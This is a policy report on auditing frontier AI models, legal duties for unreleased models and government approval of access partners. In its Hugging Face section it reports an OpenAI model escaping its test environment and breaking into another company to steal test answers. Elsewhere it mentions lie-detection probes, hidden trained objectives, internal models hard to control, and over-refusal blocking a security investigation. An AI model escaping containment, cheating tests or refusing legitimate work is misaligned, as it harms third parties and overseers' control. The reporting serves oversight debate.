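Access mattered much more when the probe had to detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how well they separated manipulated responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A probe given only the model's final predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it used. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

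The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 of a model's replies and no access to its internal layers. They scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

Those scores were for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67. On one kind, they did no better than guessing for two of the models, and deeper access sometimes made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes probably learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

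They conclude that rules for audits should set access, data and computing power together, based on what the auditor is trying to find out. None of their tasks involved hacking, and the first two used tiny models with five inputs, so the exact figures don't carry over to Mythos. The point about resources probably still applies, because an academic with an account but no budget could not repeat a search on the scale of Project Glasswing.

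### The fight over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised outside evaluators "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements.

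Both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

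Another person told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. For example, details about how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help a competitor copy its methods, but they could also show the public how quickly more dangerous models might arrive.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports,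 usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators disclose large cuts.

That was a change for OpenAI. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's entire post.

### METR at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and office space. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

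| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risks | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | METR may have to wait while Anthropic checks for redactions | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
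| Ending the arrangement | Access depends on Anthropic's continued consent | Access depends on OpenAI's continued consent |

Broad access lets METR follow up problems it didn't expect. An OpenAI assessor that finds something outside its agreed scope may have to renegotiate. But OpenAI uses four assessors with different specialities, and one might notice a problem that another misses. METR works with both companies, so any plan to limit evaluators to one laboratory at a time can't have applied to whole organisations.

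Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but both get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

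METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

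The agreement for that assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the "narrow" redactions described in October. Much of the work took place before the October announcement, so later reports may contain more evidence. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

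### A few insiders or thousands of outsiders

Even a heavily redacted assessment can contain information the public would not otherwise have. Anthropic's public risk report for August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers from the confidential version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

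METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even thousands of people questioning Fable could not have reached this judgment, because it depended on records of Anthropic's research.

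Deep access can also reveal more about the model itself. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government regulator that the bank can't dismiss.

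Gyges also questioned METR's independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

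METR's November reports answer part of this criticism, because METR contradicted Anthropic on an important point and Anthropic either could not or did not stop it from publishing. But one disagreement can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product launch and Anthropic could end METR's access. Because of the redactions, outsiders also can't tell whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

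Irene Solaiman, who developed the idea of a release gradient and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Repeatable tests are hard to arrange when only six people can see the evidence. Embedded evaluators can more easily learn what a company knows about its model, while a large public is better at finding rare failures and correcting evaluators' mistakes. The public can help test Mythos only where Fable behaves the same way.

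Government testers don't depend on developers for funding, but they have their own problems with independence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order restricting Fable and Mythos. That order also applied to foreign testers, so the US government could cut off AISI even if Anthropic wanted to keep working with it.

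Since October, Defense Access has let more outsiders use Mythos with looser filters. Some of them may notice failures that METR and AISI missed. But Anthropic set up the program for security work rather than for studying its models, and it can withdraw a member's access.

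## Which legal duties cover a model that is not publicly released

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. A company can't cancel its legal duties in the same way, but lawmakers often tie those duties to an event, such as a product going on sale. If that event never happens, the duties may never apply, however dangerous the model is.

An AI model can break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026. Tying legal duties to a sale therefore makes less sense for AI models than for cars, which can't hit pedestrians while they are still in the factory.

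The main laws in California, New York and the European Union generally treat giving approved partners access to a model as releasing it. A developer has fewer duties for a model it keeps entirely to itself, and most of what it must report about that model is confidential.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party for use".

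A model counts as deployed however few third parties can use it. If Mythos Preview exceeded the computing threshold, as it very probably did, Anthropic deployed it when it gave about 50 organisations access in April. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. A system card can serve as the report, and Anthropic published one on the day it announced Mythos Preview.

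The law exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. METR could therefore test an unreleased model without obliging the developer to publish anything. A developer might also describe an early partner programme as an evaluation, but this would be hard to argue for Project Glasswing, whose partners used the model to find flaws in their own software.

The duties are less clear when a developer gives partners looser filters on a model the public already has. A developer must produce a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. Anthropic could reasonably treat Mythos 5.2 as a modified version of Fable 5.2 or as the same model with different settings.

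Some products, such as Claude Security, give customers only a model's output. A lawyer could similarly argue either way about whether Anthropic has made Mythos "available" to Claude Security's customers.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps internal. But a large developer's published framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

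Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, whether or not the model is public. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California officials have few ways to check what developers tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists and customers can't try out internal models, so for those the state depends mostly on whistleblowers. SB 53 does provide a channel for employees' reports. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate.

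### New York's RAISE Act

According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It therefore imposed no duties in December 2026.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" in the same words, with the same exception for development and evaluation. Approved-partner access will therefore require a public transparency report in New York as well. The two laws also define catastrophic risk identically, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

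New York's RAISE Act will be stricter about timing than California's law. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. They will send these reports, along with their summaries of risks from internal use, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. To send the summaries less often than every three months, a developer will need the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, Davis Polk notes that the act has no whistleblower protections, which matter most for models that only employees can see.

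New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it can "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, so this duty begins before release. But the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contact details, so officials won't learn from it what the model can do unless the new office asks for more.

The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A developer might train and run a model on servers in Texas and let staff in Manhattan use it remotely. It is debatable whether that model is "operating" in New York, and the new office may have to settle the question in its rules.

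### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply upon "placing on the market", which the Act defines as the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. This includes supplying a model for use in the course of business, even if the customer pays nothing.

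A single approved partner in the EU could therefore trigger the duties. A developer could avoid this part of the Act by approving only organisations elsewhere. Glasswing's launch partners were all American, although some have staff in Europe who may have used the model.

Once a model is on the EU market, its developer must prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

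Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The first report of a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

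The AI Act is hardest to interpret for models that a developer uses only internally. A company's own use of an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, can trigger duties. The Act has no equivalent trigger for the underlying general-purpose models, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On this reading, the developer has no duties under the Act for a model it only uses itself.

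Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, supports a broader reading. It exempts a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies the duties could apply if a developer relied on an internal model to run something it sells. But recitals only help courts interpret EU law and can't create duties that the articles leave out.

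The same recital is clearer about products such as Claude Security. If a developer builds its own model into a system it sells in the EU, the model counts as on the market, even if customers never use it directly.

The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the $10^{25}$ threshold, which can happen before training ends. But this rule applies to "providers", a term the Act defines by reference to placing a model on the market. A developer that never intended to sell the model could argue that it didn't have to notify anyone.

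### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would go further than any of these laws in regulating internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

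The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses almost the same definition of "deploy" as the state laws, but it would let a developer postpone the public report if its partners were bound to confidentiality for security reasons. The developer would instead have to send the report to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and publish it once it deployed the model without those conditions. Under this rule, Anthropic could have launched a programme like Glasswing without publishing a system card, provided its partners had agreed to confidentiality. The government would still have received the information, but outsiders would have had even less of it when they argued about Mythos Preview in April.

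For internal models, the bill would add outside checks that the state laws lack. Every large developer would have to pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation. Its staff would assess the risks, including those from internal use, at least every six months, and would have a legal right to see the developer's unredacted records and interview its employees. The developer could impose security rules on the staff, but the staff would have to disclose any significant limits on their access.

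The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, be renewable and require a written explanation from the secretary. These orders would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. In June, Lutnick restricted Fable and Mythos through a letter that included no explanation.

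The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors want a single national standard, so they presumably mean to replace the matching parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but a court might question whether existing state laws count as "new". Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, while the bill sets no delay for the limits on state law, so the state duties could lapse months before some of the federal ones began.

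| Law | Public release | Access for approved partners | Internal deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Public report at launch; incidents reported to the state within 15 days | Same, unless partners mainly develop or evaluate the model | No public report on the model; confidential risk summaries; incidents reported within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Public report at launch; incidents reported to the state within 72 hours | Same, with the same exception | Disclosure statement before development; confidential risk summaries; incidents reported within 72 hours |
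| EU AI Act and Code | Public summary of training data; risk report and incident reports to the AI Office | Same, if the developer supplies the model in the EU | Disputed; probably no duties unless a product sold in the EU depends on the model |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Public report at launch; outside audits; incidents reported to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Same, but the public report can wait if partners are bound to confidentiality | Outside audits; confidential risk summaries; incidents reported within 72 hours; possible emergency orders |

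### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how these rules work when an unreleased model causes harm. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the model was its own.

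OpenAI went public even though, according to Goyal and colleagues, the incident didn't trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury. Here the model broke into another company, and nobody is known to have been hurt.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The public accounts describe nothing close to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
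3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but without any known injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues' conclusion is probably right, but the fourth kind leaves some room to dispute it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the model would deceive its developer, so the exception for tests may not apply. Even so, breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and a prosecutor would also have to show the greater risk of catastrophe.

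The RAISE Act uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline wouldn't have helped. The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury from the first and third categories. Loss of control would be enough, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the break-in to the Commerce Department. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, called that same week's breakout from a developer's test environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

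Even the bill would not have covered the Discord group's unapproved use of Mythos Preview in April, because the group got into an account and the bill's definition includes unauthorised access only to the weights.

Goyal and colleagues also mention that autonomous OpenAI agents breached Australian government websites, though it is less clear than in the Hugging Face case whether the agents ran on an unreleased model. The Hugging Face case is confirmed, and it is enough to show that withholding a model from customers doesn't keep everyone else safe from it. One case can't establish how often such accidents happen, and developers have few legal duties to report the smaller ones.

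### The proposal to keep the strongest models internal

The gap in the rules for internal models matters more if developers stop releasing their best ones. In November, Mills reported for Axios that this was under discussion at both Anthropic and OpenAI (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

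Some of the people Mills interviewed thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers might then get a model's results without using the model itself, as Claude Security customers already do. This may well not count as deployment under SB 53, so California might not require a public report on the most powerful models in existence.

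The companies can already publish impressive results from a model without releasing the model or publishing anything about its risks. Mills said that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

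Most of Mills's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models they described. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Neither company's reply gives outsiders a way to check whether that fear is justified.

### Whether duties should begin before release

One argument for imposing duties before release is that some risks exist before any customer gets access. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as training produces them, and a model can escape during a test. Employees may also use a model for months to write code and design its successors. If a model with hidden faults does much of that work, the faults could affect later models before anyone outside the company has seen the first one.

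Duties that begin at release also give developers a reason to delay it. A company that releases a model must publish a report and face questions about it, while one that keeps the model internal sends a confidential summary to a state office. The burden of a report is probably too small to decide whether a company releases a model. But the incentive to delay would grow if lawmakers made the duties for released models much heavier and left the duties for internal models unchanged.

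Developers object that earlier reporting would expose their secrets. Rivals could learn from a description of an unreleased model which research had worked, and a government file on several companies' most dangerous models would be a tempting target for spies. California and New York partly address this by limiting which officials can see the summaries. The summaries could still be hacked or leaked, but developers can leave out their most valuable secrets, such as the weights and training code, because officials don't need them to judge most risks.

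Giving outside reviewers access to the model itself is riskier than sending them a summary. Malicious evaluators could leak what they learn, and they could also use a version without safeguards for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues raise this danger but think companies can probably manage it.

Cost is a weaker objection when the law covers only the largest companies, because a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an audit. Finding qualified people may be harder. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with the time or experience to set up secure access for outsiders. They suggest appointing one person to manage each evaluation and using common standards so the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. Reviewers may also be scarce, and the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly government study of whether there are enough verification organisations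 to meet demand and whether they are really independent of the industry.

Developers are also limited in what they can report at the start of training, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. An early report could cover the model's planned size and the security of its weights, but an assessment of its abilities has to wait until there is something to test. The natural time for that assessment is before employees begin using the model widely. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but it leaves them to decide what counts as extensive.

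The objections are weakest for incident reports, because a developer that has lost control of a model can tell a regulator what happened without explaining how it built the model. Hugging Face had already found the intruder itself but needed to know whose model it was. No American law required OpenAI to tell the government.

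## Who decides which organisations are approved

The laws on reports and audits don't determine who may use a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their partners themselves. By July the White House was reportedly choosing some partners, and in August it finished a set of rules but declined to publish them.

### The developers' own lists

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing and named only the twelve launch partners. A private company generally has no legal duty to publish its criteria for accepting customers, explain a refusal or hear an appeal. Excluded organisations could lobby Anthropic for a place but couldn't force an outside review of its decision. OpenAI had the same discretion when it released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week later.

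CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was the most surprising absence from Anthropic's list. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* cited Axios reports that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the launch, while the NSA was already using it. Anthropic may not have been solely responsible, because it was in a legal dispute with the administration and the White House was still working to make a version of Mythos available to various agencies.

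### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump gave the government a role in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. The order told several agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days. It has three steps:

1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its hacking ability and a classified threshold.
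2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The final version added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult. Ten days after Trump signed it, the commerce secretary barred foreigners from using Fable and Mythos.

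The order's two aims for choosing partners are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Many companies could claim to serve either aim, but the order doesn't specify how to choose among them, or whose decision is final if a developer wants a partner and the government objects.

The executive order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Such orders usually include a clause to this effect, and a rejected company might still be able to sue under another law. But the company would first have to establish whether officials or the developer had rejected it, and each could attribute the decision to the other.

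CISA is in a better position under the order than it was in April. It helps design the process, and it must make it easier for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 partners, which it did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". They accessed the model through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack.

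An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), described the partners as approved by the administration. OpenAI's own wording, that it shared a list of names, is weaker, since a company can do that without asking for permission. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the release two days earlier, and Lutnick's order against Anthropic was still in force.

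OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company accepted the delay but objected to making the process permanent, on the grounds that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Some of Trump's allies in the technology industry were unhappy too. David Sacks, who had publicly argued the government's case against Anthropic, warned that the United States would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

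### Who was choosing in July

On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had started to decide which organisations could use the newest models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official replied that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, took the report to mean that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, although the White House called participation voluntary.

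The official's denial was narrower than the allegation, since a government could let the developer choose the release date and still object to some of the partners. The US government had also formally approved a list at least once, when Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 in June. He could do that because the export controls were in force. Once he had lifted them, any government influence over the lists depended on the developers' cooperation.

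How freely AI developers cooperated with the government is disputed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so companies now ask for permission the law doesn't require. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Its main worry is favouritism, such as officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting its Democratic counterpart.

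The Center offers this as a hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that officials have done anything like it. But the order of events in June supports its argument about pressure. OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by refusing the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework on time. The official wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios expected it to cover which trusted partners would get early access. The order makes the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework. When asked about this, the official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

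Some companies knew more than the public did. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reported that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia would also see the details.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day to ask who made these decisions, by what criteria and under what law (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether an affected company would get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

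Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). TechRadar reported that it wanted a court to order disclosure of the unclassified parts by 30 September. The act covers only government records, so even a complete victory would not reveal lists that Anthropic or OpenAI had not shared with the government.

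The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that trusted-partner status was by then perhaps one of the most sought-after positions in corporate America, but that people outside the administration were confused about how it worked.

Anthropic's own rules became clearer in October with the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program. A security researcher can join the lowest tier without involving the White House. It is unclear how the government's vetting for the top tier relates to the trusted partner list.

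| Stage | Who chose the partners | Public criteria | Reasons or appeal for those refused | Who reviews mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing (April) | Anthropic | General aims | At Anthropic's discretion | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | OpenAI, with the names shared with the government | None in OpenAI's announcement | No public procedure | Unknown |
| Trusted partners (August framework) | Developers and the government together | Two general aims in the order | The order creates no right to either | Unknown |
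| Anthropic's tiers (since October) | Anthropic, with government help for the top tier | Eligibility rules for each tier | At Anthropic's discretion | Anthropic |

### Who was left out

Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source AI companies from its talks about the framework. Meta and Nvidia, which both offer open models, were exceptions and were among the companies due to see the details. The White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that a separate group for sharing information about software flaws included open-source developers, but he didn't name them (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

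Foreign governments also had trouble getting access. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), in early July the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before giving them to the UK AI Security Institute (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is a reasonable aim, but the British institute had produced much of the independent evidence about Mythos Preview in April, so making it wait would also delay everyone who relies on its results.

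Academics had no obvious way to get access at first, as none of Glasswing's named launch partners was a university. The executive order lets agencies share their assessments of models with researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. RUSI, a British security think tank, argued that because outside evaluators help developers find jailbreaks, they will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Academics can now apply for Defense Access, but only for security work.

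The clearest example of the harm is Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model broke into in July. The senators wrote that the company had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. Its staff were doing the kind of work that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to support. But a company may not know it needs special access until someone has broken in, and by then it can't wait weeks for approval.

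### Whether approval favours large companies

The current arrangements could benefit both the large developers that helped write the rules and the large companies that get the models early as partners.

The argument against the developers is that they have information their rivals lack. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could entrench those companies and give them too much influence over their own regulation. Stan (2026) similarly argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a developer that knows the rules can plan its tests and release date around them, while a smaller rival may find out late that the government wants to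 examine its model for a month.

The White House's vetting framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models, so many small developers might avoid the review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models the government had restricted, had lost the most by August. The evidence shows that large developers had better access to officials, but it doesn't yet show that this won them customers at smaller companies' expense.

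Early access could also give partners an advantage over their competitors. A large security firm with Mythos can offer its clients a better search for flaws than a small firm without it. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers on their lists of approved partners, which could mean the two companies were rewarding good customers.

A developer choosing partners purely for safety would still approve many large companies that buy a lot of AI, because they also tend to run a lot of important software. A flaw in Windows, for example, endangers far more people than one in a program with a thousand users. To tell whether a developer favours its customers, an outsider would need to compare approval rates for customers and other applicants whose software is equally important. Neither company has published the figures needed for this comparison.

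Anthropic's lists have also become less exclusive since April. Big companies still have an advantage in the higher tiers, because small firms will find the stricter security rules harder to meet.

### Partners with a reason to keep quiet

Some partners have a financial interest in the developer's success. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. Any partner that relies on a model might hesitate to criticise a developer that can withdraw it.

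Yet Amazon's behaviour is the best evidence against this charge. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, but it still alerted US officials to the reported jailbreak of Fable. It did not tell the public, though, and outsiders learned of its role from journalists. The case suggests that a partner with a conflict of interest may still report what it considers a serious danger. It is weaker evidence about whether partners would publicly complain of false alarms or exaggerated claims.

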